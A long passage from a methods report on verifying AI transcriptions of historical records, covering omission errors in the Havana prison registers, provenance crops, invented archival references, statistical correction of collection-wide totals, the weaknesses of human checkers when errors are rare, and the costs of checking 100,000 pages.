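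Published accuracy figures can also overlook omissions. The rates for the patent registers cover only entries that matched the corrected version, so skipped patents don't lower them. By that measure, Griesshaber and Streb's research assistants, working by hand, got 97.9% of patent numbers right. Out of all 1,385 patents on the pages, they got 1,329 right, or 96.0%. The AI's figure falls less, from 99.5% to 99.0%. The assistants had accidentally skipped some patents, which the researchers suspected the AI of inventing when they first compared the two versions.

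A mismatch alone does not show whether the typist or the machine is wrong. In the 1921 physicians' register, Dahl and colleagues' best method left 1,569 manually typed records without a machine match and 2,327 machine records without a typed match. Someone has to look at the page images to decide whether one side omitted the record or the other invented it. Comparing the two lists also cannot reveal physicians whom both the typists and the machine missed.

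Some sources make omissions easier to find. The physicians' register prints the number of physicians under a town's heading, so an overseer could compare that number with the number of records extracted for the town. The German patent office numbered patents consecutively, so a gap in the extracted numbers may indicate a missed entry. The gap may also be in the registers themselves, because around 4,000 numbers never entered the registers for 1917 and 1918.

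Zhou and Snyder use printed totals in the same way. Their system accepts a column of votes only if it adds up exactly to the printed total, and it never alters a digit to make the sum work. If the column doesn't add up but two readers confirm every figure, the system releases it with a warning that the book's arithmetic is wrong. It withholds the rest. Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, it accepted 2,042, flagged 118 and withheld 41. Official returns confirmed 933 of the 934 accepted sums the researchers could test. But this check cannot catch two errors that cancel out, or a column of votes under the wrong candidate's name.

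Notes in a margin have no total to check them against, and an omission there can lead to a false claim later. If the assistant skips a note of a prisoner's second offence, a search of the database will count that prisoner as a first offender. A checker has no passage to look up for the claim "no second offence", because it came from an omission.

### The Havana prison registers

The registers of the Real Cárcel, the royal prison of colonial Havana, contain many such notes. The British Library's Endangered Archives Programme, in *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, describes them as detailed records of thousands of men, women and children, both free and enslaved. Twelve volumes totalling tens of thousands of pages give each prisoner's name, age, legal condition, alleged offence and fate. A historian in Havana photographed them page by page. Three colleagues in Glasgow help lead the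 project, which uses an AI model to read the handwriting.

One of the leaders, Sanjurjo, reports that the model is quick and mostly accurate, and that its characteristic error is "not invention but omission". It leaves out a marginal annotation, a second offence or the brief line that records a prisoner's death. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, which are obvious to anyone who compares them with the page, because a checker has to look specifically for what is missing.

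The team designed its workflow on the assumption that there would be errors. It has four main parts:

- **Blind double readings.** As in double keying, comparing the two readings exposes a marginal note that only one of them includes, but not one that both skip.
- **Confidence for each field.** A prisoner's name may be perfectly clear while the sentence is smudged. One score for the whole entry would hide the difference.
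- **Separate fields for what was read and what was inferred.** The evidence for each inference stays attached to it.
- **Documented corrections.** A correction joins the earlier value in a dated sequence instead of overwriting it. If the correction turns out to be wrong, the first reading is still there.

An invented entry shows what the separation of reading from inference does. A 34-year-old man enters the prison in 1839:

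| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How old was he? | 34 | read on the page |
| When was he born? | 1804 or 1805 | inferred from his age and the date of entry |
| Why did he steal? | not recorded | unknown |

Without the last column, a historian might cite 1805 as the prison's record of his birth. If someone later corrected the age to 54, nobody would know that the birth year had to change as well.

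Sanjurjo also has students mark claims as read, inferred or unknown, and state what evidence would settle an unknown one. *AI Historian* (2026) is a system that dates events in people's lives from scattered texts. It similarly keeps the source sentence for each piece of evidence, the steps of the inference and any uncertainty, so that historians can check its dates against the original texts.

Recording confidence by field helps only if the confidence reflects how likely each entry is to be correct, and a model's rating of its own certainty is unreliable. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, recommends asking for a one-sentence reason for each answer instead of a rating, because the researcher can check the reason. Sanjurjo doesn't explain how the Havana team arrives at its confidence scores.

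Sanjurjo also doesn't give counts of omissions and inventions, so the finding is an experienced reader's judgment about one collection. Other evidence is mixed. In *Who Fails Where?*, omissions were among the main errors left in dates and numbers. In one failure that Vafaie and colleagues describe, the model extracted only one of several victims named on a card. But of the five worst errors in the patent sample, two were omissions, two were inventions and one was a substituted word. Gemini's 450 false tags in Polay's test were inventions or misclassifications.

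The source probably matters, because prison registers have marginal notes that can be overlooked, while a printed list of patents has few. The task may matter too. Polay considers a false entry worse than a missed one, and designed a small model accordingly. That priority suits an index of traders, where a false name sends every later user on a useless search. But in a register of prisoners, a missed line may be the only record of someone's death.

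Some false claims would pass a check of every field. When the Havana team asked models to write prisoners' biographies, the models kept producing stories of adversity, striving and redemption, whatever the instructions. The registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. A biography could get the name, age, prison term and release date right and still give a false account of the life. To catch this, a checker has to ask what in the source supports each sentence, including sentences that contain no facts to look up.

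### Provenance records and cropped images

Every value in the Havana database has its own provenance record. If that record gives the image and the position on the page, software can crop the image to that spot and show it beside the claim. The checker sees "Thomas Weller, £8 10s." next to a photograph of the clerk's line and can accept, correct or query it in seconds. Without the crop, finding the right volume, page and line might take five minutes, so checking 500 claims would take a full working week instead of an hour or two.

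Griesshaber and Streb built a similar screen for suspicious patents. It showed the page at the top and the extracted values below, where an assistant could edit them. In one case, the model read patent 609 as 600 because the lower part of the 9 was faint. Software flagged the number because another patent already had it, and the assistant could resolve the conflict by looking at the page.

A narrow crop can also make a false claim look true. A crop of Weller's line shows £3 10s. but not the heading above it, "Bills not yet settled". A crop of one entry in the physicians' register may leave out the town heading. Adding the top of the page could suggest the wrong town, because the line printed there names only the first town on the page, and a physician listed further down may live in another. In the Iowa returns for 1888, some tables continue onto a facing page that has no row labels, so no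 crop from that page can show which township a figure belongs to.

Deletions cause similar problems. On one of Vafaie and colleagues' cards, someone had crossed out values and written in others. A crop around an old value might show that it was crossed out but not what replaced it. If a clerk cancelled a whole page with one diagonal stroke, a crop of a single line might show only a short mark or nothing.

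The overseer can reduce these risks by showing the whole line, adding a separate crop of the heading that governs it, and letting the checker open the full page with one click. The assistant's choice of heading is also a claim, so someone needs to check a sample of entries on full pages without the crops. Crops also can't reveal lines the assistant missed, because it can't crop a line it never noticed.

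### When the checker sees only quotations

A crop is a kind of quotation, and researchers have tested how well people judge answers about a text when they see only quotations from it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, but passages that other people had selected from the text did.

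Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people who could read a story argue before a judge who could not. The debaters could show the judge genuine quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when only one person argued, for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as the debaters, and software checked their quotations against the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate.

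Real quotations evidently help, but they did not stop a lone advocate from misleading many judges. A quotation can be accurate and still leave out the next sentence, which an opponent has a reason to bring up. An overseer could therefore give a second model the full page and ask it for the strongest evidence against each claim. The person checking would then see the crop that supports the claim about the payment to Weller, along with the heading that contradicts it, if the second model finds that heading.

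The experiments used typed stories, so software could confirm a quotation by finding the same words in the text. For a manuscript, software can only search the transcription. If the transcriber misread the clerk's 3 as an 8 and entered "8 10 0", a quotation of "8 10 0" will still pass, so the checker also needs the image.

### References to documents that do not exist

A provenance record is useful only if the document it cites exists. Ferrara warns that language models can invent references. An invented archival reference may look exactly like a real one, with a plausible collection name, box and folio.

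Archives and libraries already deal with invented references. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned users of its archives that tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot can produce references to records that do not exist. It also said that failing to find a reference does not mean the organisation is withholding a document. The same year, a librarian at the Library of Virginia estimated that about 15% of the reference questions it received by email came from ChatGPT, some of them with invented citations. A librarian can usually establish quite quickly that a book does not exist, but this is much harder for a unique letter because the catalogue may not list it.

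An overseer can prevent most invented references by not letting the model write them. If an archive supplies the images, ordinary software can attach the file name and shelf mark to each image and copy both into every claim drawn from it. If the assistant searches for its own sources, someone has to confirm that the reference is in the catalogue, that the document at that reference contains the passage, and that the passage supports the claim. A real reference attached to a false claim may do more damage than an invented one, because a reader who checks only the catalogue will find the reference there and be reassured.

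### Correcting a total for the whole collection

Many claims are about a whole collection. Suppose an assistant goes through 50,000 ledger entries and reports that 20% of them record a debt. No single page can confirm this, and rereading all the entries is impractical. Researchers can instead check a random sample of entries and use the results to correct the figure, without finding every mistake.

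Someone reads 500 random entries from the images and decides whether each records a debt. The reader and the assistant agree on 475. In 20 entries, the reader finds a debt that the assistant missed, and in the other five, the assistant reported a debt that isn't there. The assistant's count for the sample is therefore 15 too low, or 3 percentage points. Adding this to the figure for the whole collection gives:

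Corrected share = 20% + 3% = 23%

The sample could be unrepresentative by chance, so the corrected figure has a margin of error. It depends on how often the two disagree (5%) and on the average difference between them (3%):

Margin = 1.96 × √((0.05 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.019

The share of entries with a debt is therefore 23%, give or take about 2 points. That is about 11,500 debts instead of the 10,000 the assistant reported.

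The assistant's readings still make the estimate more precise. If the overseer had relied on the 500 human readings alone, the margin would have been about 3.7 points, and getting it down to 2 would have taken about 1,800 human readings. The assistant helps this much because it agrees with the human reader so often. If it disagreed on a quarter of entries, this simple correction would be less precise than the 500 human readings alone.

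Angelopoulos, Bates, Fannjiang, Jordan and Zrnic developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which extends it from simple averages to other statistics, such as the relationship between two variables. Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei (2023) developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It works even if some entries are more likely to be checked than others, as long as the overseer knows each entry's chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. Each difference between reader and assistant then counts in proportion to the number of entries it represents:

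Corrected total = machine total + sum of (human value − machine value) / chance of selection

In the example, every entry had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each of the 15 net missed debts stands for 100, which adds 1,500. The weights would differ if 5,000 of the entries were on damaged pages and the overseer checked 250 of those and 250 of the 45,000 on clean pages. Each checked entry from a damaged page would then stand for 20 entries, and each from a clean page for 180. If the reader found 15 net missed debts on damaged pages and five on clean ones, the correction would be 15 × 20 + 5 × 180, or 1,200. Treating all 500 as one ordinary random sample would give 2,000.

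Random selection is essential. An overseer who checks only the entries that two models disagree on, or that look odd, learns nothing about the rest, so the method has no basis for a correction, however many entries someone reads. Checks that people have already made for other reasons can't simply be added to the sample either.

An overall correction can also leave a false trend in place. Suppose half the entries are from the 1820s and half from the 1840s, and the true share of debts is 23% in both decades. If the assistant finds 18% in the earlier, more faded ledgers and 22% in the later ones, its average is 20%, as before, but borrowing seems to have grown. Adding 3 points to both decades doesn't remove the false growth, so the overseer has to estimate a separate correction for each. Ferrara cites research in which changing the model or its instructions altered the size of an estimated relationship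 and sometimes reversed it. The usual margins of error may not reveal this problem.

A simple random sample works poorly for rare events. In Ferrara's example, one newspaper page in a thousand reports a lynching, so a system that finds none is right about 99.9% of pages. A random sample of 500 pages would probably contain no lynchings either, so the correction would be zero. The overseer can instead check a larger share of the pages most likely to matter, such as those that mention mob violence, and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results as above. The reader also needs a written definition of what to count. Newspapers seldom used the word "lynching" for such killings before the 1880s, so a reader and a model could both read a report perfectly and still classify it differently.

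The correction moves the machine's count towards what the human reader would have counted, so if the reader mistakes advance payments for debts, the corrected figure will include them. The correction also covers only the 50,000 entries the assistant extracted. If the assistant skipped 4% of the entries in the ledgers, the corrected total leaves out any debts among those 2,100 or so.

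## Do people still catch errors when most of what they check is right?

Proofreading, arbitration and random audits all depend on a person looking at the page and noticing errors. A good AI transcription makes this harder in two ways. Someone who has just read "Thos Weller mason 8 10 0" in the transcription expects the blotted figure on the page to be an 8. After finding no errors in the last two hundred payments, they may also just glance at the next one.

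Experiments on related tasks suggest that people often catch fewer errors, sometimes far fewer, when most of what they check is right. Most of these experiments used mammograms, data sheets or letters on a screen rather than old handwriting, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Correcting a draft or typing from the page

In *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023), correcting a machine's draft took less than half as long as typing from scratch. Nine people transcribed the same nine typewritten pages in Kwak'wala, an endangered language of the northwest coast of North America. Each person typed three pages from scratch and corrected machine drafts of the other six. Different people got drafts of different pages, so slow typists and hard pages did not distort the comparison.

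Accuracy seemed to hold up, since only one of the 81 transcriptions differed from the most experienced participant's version by 1% of characters or more. But that participant probably worked from drafts on most pages too, and a machine error that both people accepted would not count as a difference. The drafts were also poor. Even the better of the two recognition systems got more than a fifth of words wrong on these texts, so participants had no chance to get used to drafts without errors.

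Linguists who mark up the grammar of sentences have compared quality more directly, with conflicting results. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting the output of an accurate parser, a program that analyses grammar, was faster and more consistent than working from scratch, with no loss of quality. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that analyses based on a parser's output were worse than human ones. It also cites an earlier study in which people who edited a machine's output agreed with each other more. Consistency is weak evidence of quality here, since people who start from the same draft tend to keep the same mistakes.

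In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) deliberately made errors while entering 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Retyping the data and comparing the two versions was substantially more accurate than checking by eye or reading aloud. In an earlier poster on the same methods, *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), checking by eye left 2.4 times as many errors as retyping, and reading aloud with a partner left 4.7 times as many, although retyping took 45% longer than checking by eye. This is evidence against documentary editors' preference for reading aloud in pairs, at least when the readers are students and the source is a data sheet.

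The students who retyped still made mistakes, by making the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person.

### When errors are rare

Psychologists have studied rare targets for decades, usually by showing people a series of screens and asking whether each contains a target, such as a T among Ls. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combine 62 comparisons from 29 publications and report that making targets rare can raise the share of them that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

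People can still tell a target from its surroundings when targets are rare, but they want more evidence before reporting one. Their attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on either 10% or 50% of screens and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. A distracted checker may just need a break, but one who has become too reluctant to report errors needs to expect more of them.

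How rare transcription errors are depends on whether the checker works by page or by line. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of the fur-trade letters has about three wrong words a page, so someone checking page by page will find an error on most pages. In a ledger with 1% of payments wrong, someone checking line by line will find nothing wrong on 99 lines out of 100, which makes errors rarer than in most of the experiments.

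People who check transcriptions have one advantage over participants in many of these experiments, because they seldom get feedback. The participants learned after every screen whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe tasks, such as spotting road hazards, in which rare targets caused extra misses only when people got this feedback. Being told "correct" after every "nothing there" apparently teaches people to keep giving that answer.

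### When the advice is wrong

A machine's text also serves as advice about what the page says, and in some experiments people have followed bad advice even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

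The PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a task closer to proofreading, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to 18 patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked more than 3,000 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and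 3%. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little.

The equivalent in a transcription is "[illegible]", which FromThePage points out human transcribers are normally willing to write. A checker who sees a fluent reading of a damaged word may let it stand even when nobody can read the word. But the film study probably exaggerates the danger, because its participants could not consult the film the way a proofreader can consult the page.

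Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did give people the source. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. People's success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's value | Share of cases people caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
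| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the written rules for what to count | 31% |

People checked the last seven values about equally well whether the first three were all correct or all wrong, which is the result that should most reassure an overseer. However, three correct values is a very short run, and four of the remaining seven were wrong, so the experiment does not show how well people would check after a thousand correct lines.

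People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of people made no difference. Having to type in the correct value made people less likely to call a value wrong, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct values.

### Checking a hand you cannot read

By the People, the Library of Congress's volunteer transcription project, lets volunteers paste in AI text but warns them about it. The library's *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?* (2026) argues that people who use AI because they can't read the original "probably also do not have the skills to check" the result, and so should not submit it. The library also says AI is usually worse than people at old handwriting. That is now doubtful for the best models on English letters, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a better model's errors are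 more plausible and take more skill to spot.

Transkribus takes nearly the opposite view. In *How to run a volunteer transcription project*, Prokop (2026) says that even someone who could never read a seventeenth-century hand alone can spot a wrong letter in a draft, and that many volunteers learn the script this way. Transkribus sells the software that makes the drafts, but the Kwak'wala study gives the claim some support. Seven of its nine participants had no experience of the language, and their transcriptions were still close to the expert's.

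Those pages were typewritten, so anyone could match the letter shapes. In the medieval English court rolls, "i", "n" and "m" are usually one, two and three short strokes, and a reader needs Latin to tell where one letter ends and the next begins. The scribes also left letters out of about half the words. Zhang and colleagues examined one case in which Gemini changed a correct "ea" to "eam", even though the manuscript was especially clear there. A novice who noticed the extra "m" might well assume the scribe had left it out.

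Even trained readers can struggle with documents outside their specialty. One medievalist on that team had studied old handwriting, but mainly in English and non-legal Latin. A case that the two specialists could transcribe in about an hour might take this colleague several hours and repeated questions to them.

The Library of Congress's view therefore holds for plausible errors and Prokop's for visible ones. As drafts improve, a larger share of the remaining errors are plausible ones. Prokop reports that a British project on 25,000 wills cut its model's character error rate from about 11% to below 4% by retraining it on lines that volunteers had corrected. The volunteers now have fewer obvious errors to find, and any errors they miss can go back into the training data as correct readings.

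### Tired supervisors and a different job for AI

Supervising AI can be tiring even for someone skilled. *Botsitting and Moral Disengagement* (Brumfield, 2026) describes ten days of supervising AI coding agents. The agents revised hundreds of files of test code for FromThePage's software and increased test coverage by about as much as a usual year's work. But Brumfield moved between four or five agents at a time, returned to each after about fifteen minutes, and sometimes checked on them in the middle of the night. Brumfield found the work more draining than programming, though less intense.

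Brumfield connects this with a Work AI Institute report on heavy but uncritical users of AI in companies. These users begin to pass on results they don't understand, then stop questioning the output, and may reach "moral disengagement", in which they no longer feel responsible for it. In the institute's survey, heavy users were 3.4 times as likely as light users to blame the tool when something went wrong. The survey doesn't show that heavy use causes this, and neither source includes a study of transcription. Brumfield is still worried about volunteers because FromThePage offers them AI drafts and second opinions. Brumfield is asking other projects what they do about it.

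An incident in 2026 suggested a way to use AI without showing its text to the transcriber. FromThePage's *We Thought This Transcriber Was a Bot* (2026) describes how an archive suspected a volunteer of secretly using AI. Each character in the volunteer's transcriptions was plausible on its own, but the sentences often made no sense. Account records showed someone spending 35 minutes on a page, which no bot would do. The volunteer turned out to be a conscientious person working through unfamiliar handwriting one letter at a time.

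FromThePage now proposes comparing finished human transcriptions with AI ones and sending the pages that differ most to a reviewer. The Library of Virginia, which is uneasy about giving volunteers AI drafts, was interested in this approach. It keeps the volunteer's reading independent of the AI's, which correcting an AI draft does not. FromThePage gives no figures for how well the comparison works. The comparison will also send good transcriptions for review wherever the AI reads badly, as Gemini did on the early German administrative records.

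### Planting known errors

An overseer can measure how much a checker misses by putting known errors into the text. Airports already use a similar method, called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener finds out straight afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must have more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

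Suppose an overseer plants 50 wrong sums among 5,000 payments from the estate's ledgers. The checker finds 40 of them and also reports 80 real errors. The checker's catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, so:

Estimated real errors = 80 / 0.8 = 100

About 20 real errors probably remain, so the audit should report an error rate of 2.0% instead of 1.6%. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total number of real errors between 90 and 120.

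The calculation is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to see as the real ones, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose a collection has 100 real errors, half of them wrong digits and half breaches of the rules for what to count. At the catch rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a checker would report about 57. If the overseer had planted only wrong digits, the catch rate for planted errors would be 82% and the estimate would be 69, which is 31 too low. If the overseer had planted both kinds and adjusted the count of each by its own catch rate, the estimate would be about 100.

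Random typing errors make poor tests for the same reason, since "Wellxr" is much easier to spot than "Moose" for "Mooss". The machine's own mistakes make better tests. The overseer can take pages that an expert has already transcribed from the images and give the checker the machine's uncorrected version.

Planted errors may also keep checkers alert. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 people searched for rare Ts and Os. Adding screens that always contained a target, and revealing it afterwards, raised detection on the ordinary screens from 68.0% to 75.6%. The improvement seems to come from expecting more targets, not from the feedback alone. But in another experiment, when every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. So planting only wrong sums may not help checkers find more wrong names.

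Planting errors to test checkers does not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also produced more false alarms, so an overseer should count how often checkers change correct readings to wrong ones. Volunteers should know in advance that some errors are tests, and software has to remove every planted error before anyone publishes the text.

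### Other ways to keep checkers independent

Rereading a random sample of checked pages blind, from the image alone, avoids having to choose realistic errors. If the checkers corrected 32 errors on those pages and a blind reader finds eight more, the checkers caught about 80% of the real errors that a careful reader can see. This adds a moderate amount of work. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues give for court rolls, checking 100 cases takes about 25 hours, and transcribing ten of them blind adds another ten hours.

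If checkers see only the words on which models disagree, errors make up a much larger share of what they check. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, more than a quarter of the flags marked real errors. The screen could show the alternatives in random order, without naming the model behind each, and offer "neither" and "illegible" as answers. Random order would stop a checker from favouring the main model's reading out of habit. The evidence for using random order comes from experiments on advice in general, not from trials with old handwriting.

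Rotating checkers may reduce boredom, and mixing sceptics with enthusiasts evens out the differences that Beck and colleagues found. But editors get better at reading a clerk's hand the longer they work on it, and a checker who changes ledgers every hour won't get that practice. Short sessions on the same clerk's pages, broken up by other work, seem a reasonable compromise, though Brumfield's experience suggests that the other work shouldn't be supervising several more AI systems.

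All of these methods need people who can read the page without help, and a project may stop training such people if its volunteers only correct drafts. The Library of Congress says that transcribing teaches volunteers the skill they need to review other people's work, and it values close reading more than the amount of text. Prokop expects people to learn by correcting instead, and some surely do, but a learner who accepts a plausible misreading learns to read those letters incorrectly.

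A project could have trainees transcribe a page and then compare their version with one an expert has approved. They would learn from their mistakes, and once they were good enough, their blind transcriptions could help measure what the regular checkers miss.

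## What does checking a whole collection involve, and what does it cost?

Archives and historians already use AI to read whole collections of handwriting, but they publish far more about their findings than about how they check the AI's readings. The University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026) describes an online map that historians built from English port books, the registers in which customs officials recorded voyages and cargoes from 1565 onwards. The University of New Mexico's *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* explains how a researcher reads fourteenth-century registers of the Crown of Aragon, a monarchy in what is now eastern Spain. FamilySearch volunteers used to type up records, but AI now reads the records first. Stephanie V. (2025), in *Exciting Changes Coming to FamilySearch Indexing*, told volunteers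 that the old typing platform would close and that they would review machine-made indexes instead.

| | Port books | Aragon registers | FamilySearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 100,000 pages | registers of about 300 pages | hundreds of millions of images |
| What people checked | not specified | apparently only the general quality | names, and in some records places, events and family relationships |
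| Who checked | not specified | apparently the researcher | volunteers |
| Error rate given | none | none | none |
| Also not disclosed | how many entries people checked or corrected | how the software chooses between two readings | the quality a record needs for publication |

### What the three projects leave open

Craig Lambert, who leads the port books project, says that the work "still needed manual checking" but went much faster with AI. That could mean someone checked every voyage or only the ones that looked odd. The size of the source is also unclear, because the announcement first mentions hundreds of thousands of pages and later about 100,000 scans. The larger number may include other documents, since *Shipping, trade, and maritime communities*, by Lambert, McAleer and colleagues, describes several hundred thousand images from port books, tax records and other sources.

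The same article shows why a correct transcription would not be enough to count ships. Port books list voyages, so historians have to work out which entries refer to the same ship. One method treats two entries as the same ship if the ship's name, master and home port all match. The *Andrew* of Ipswich had three masters in 1575–76, so this method would count it three times. Ignoring the master can instead count two ships as one. The clerks recorded five different tonnages, from 8 to 44, for the *Minion* of Southampton, which was probably two ships. Lambert and colleagues settle such cases by hand for a few counties, but consider this too slow for the whole country. An AI that misread a master's name on one voyage would create a ship that never existed, and the historians would have to look at the page to discover the error.

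For the Aragon registers, an AI agent downloads each image from a Spanish government website, sends it to Gemini and Claude separately, then merges the two transcriptions. Each register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75. The researcher considers the result good enough to search but not to cite, mainly because the dates are inconsistent. Merging can also hide the places where the models disagreed. If the software kept both readings, the researcher would have a list of doubtful dates at almost no extra cost.

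FamilySearch gives volunteers much smaller tasks. According to its *Introducing Get Involved*, a volunteer can check one name in a few seconds, and may see either every name or only those that the computer flags. But at five seconds a name, checking each of the 151 million names in the 1950 US census once would take about 210,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 people. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which sponsors FamilySearch, reports that 100 million images of US land records were added to the name-checking task in 2024.

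Volunteers can ask for records with a particular surname or from a particular place. This probably keeps them interested, but their corrections don't come from a random sample, so they can't by themselves give an error rate for the collection. Volunteers also vary in experience. In *Indexing Reviewers Training/Experience*, a thread on FamilySearch's forum, Howell (2025) asked who the new reviewers would be, and another member replied that everyone could review, "even newbies".

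Checking one name at a time can also miss a false claim. DuncanJoanne1 reports in *I am encountering many errors in AI indexing* that every Azores document they had recently checked contained mistakes. In one baptism record, the index named Antonia as the child, but she was a godmother and the child was Quiteria. A volunteer who saw only the name could correctly confirm that it was written "Antonia". FamilySearch's Family Review task, which covers relationships, is more likely to catch this error. One user's complaints don't establish how common such errors are.

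In Deseret News' *How FamilySearch is using the future to discover the past with AI*, a product manager said in 2023 that FamilySearch had processed far more documents than it had released, because many fell below its quality threshold. Users would learn much more if FamilySearch published that threshold.

### What the Virginia protocol requires

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) sets out rules that any archive can adopt, mainly about keeping control of its material. Under these rules, an archive should not let a company train a model on its material unless the company can trace outputs to specific items and the archive can enforce an order to stop. The rules generally permit systems that search or analyse documents while the archive keeps control of them.

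Several rules also help with checking:

- Every factual statement must cite the collection, the item, the place within the item where possible, and the organisation that holds it, with a link.
- The cited item must directly support the statement.
- The system must label uncertain transcriptions, and withhold anything it can't cite.
- The archive should log the date, the system's name and version, the documents it retrieved and its output, where feasible.

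Reporting a payment as £8 10s. when the ledger gives £3 10s. would break the second rule. But an archive would discover this mainly through a periodic review of "a small sample of interactions", and Lo sets neither a sample size nor a maximum error rate. An archive could therefore follow the protocol carefully and still not know how much of its transcription is wrong.

In the accompanying *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (2026), Lo varies the rules according to how well an archive has described its material. If a box has no catalogue entry beyond a record of its arrival, AI output from it counts as a draft, and an archivist must review it before release. For other material, archives can choose whether to require human review of all outputs. Adopting the toolkit is voluntary, as is signing the University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice and UVA Archival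 AI Protocol*. The *Statement*'s signatories share an anonymous ledger of requests to train AI on their collections. A similar ledger of audit results would help archives predict how accurate a model will be on their own records.

### The price of checking 100,000 pages

Suppose an archive has 100,000 handwritten pages of 200 words each, or 20 million words in all. Gemini 3 Pro transcribes them, other models read the same images, and people check every word on which the models differ. If the pages are as easy to read as the fur-trade letters in Humphries's test, and each check takes five seconds, the work looks like this:

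| Models compared with Gemini 3 Pro | Words to check | Hours | Wrong words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 420,000 | 580 | 129,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 550,000 | 770 | 99,000 |
| Both | 744,000 | 1,030 | 66,000 |
| Both, plus GPT-5.5 | 1.6 million | 2,200 | 36,000 |

The rows other than "Both" use figures from Humphries's replies to readers on Generative History. With two checking models, people spend about 18 seconds per error found. They spend more than two minutes on each additional error that GPT-5.5 exposes. Humphries decided that the fourth model wasn't worth it, which seems right for ordinary prose, though it might be worth using for a list of victims' names.

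The time per word matters as much as the number of words. Five seconds per word is in line with the estimate in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, but if 5% of the 744,000 words need two minutes from an expert, those words add 1,240 hours and more than double the total time. Difficult handwriting would raise it further. If the models disagreed on a fifth of all words, checking them would take about 5,600 hours even at five seconds each.

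Running the models on 100,000 pages would also cost $25,000 at the Aragon project's rate of 25 cents a page, which covers two readings, merging and a translation. Dahl and colleagues paid about €0.03 a page to process their printed register, which would come to about €3,000 for the same number of pages. If checkers earn $25 an hour, 1,030 hours of checking would cost about $26,000, so checking could cost about as much as running the models at the Aragon rate.

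### Checking only the words that matter

Most of those 744,000 words will never support a claim. If each page has ten words or figures that do, such as the names, dates and sums in a table of payments, the collection has one million of them. People would have to check 37,000 of these, which would take 52 hours, if the models disagreed on them as often as on other words. Names and figures may well cause more disagreements, but even three times as many would take about 155 hours.

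Checking all one million items, including those on which the models agree, would take about 1,400 hours. That is more than checking every disagreement in the full text. A random sample is a much cheaper way to find out how many errors the models share. The whole plan might then need:

| Task | Amount | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe pilot pages, two people separately | 100 pages | 20 minutes per person | 67 |
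| Check names, dates and sums on which models differ | 37,000 items | 5 seconds | 52 |
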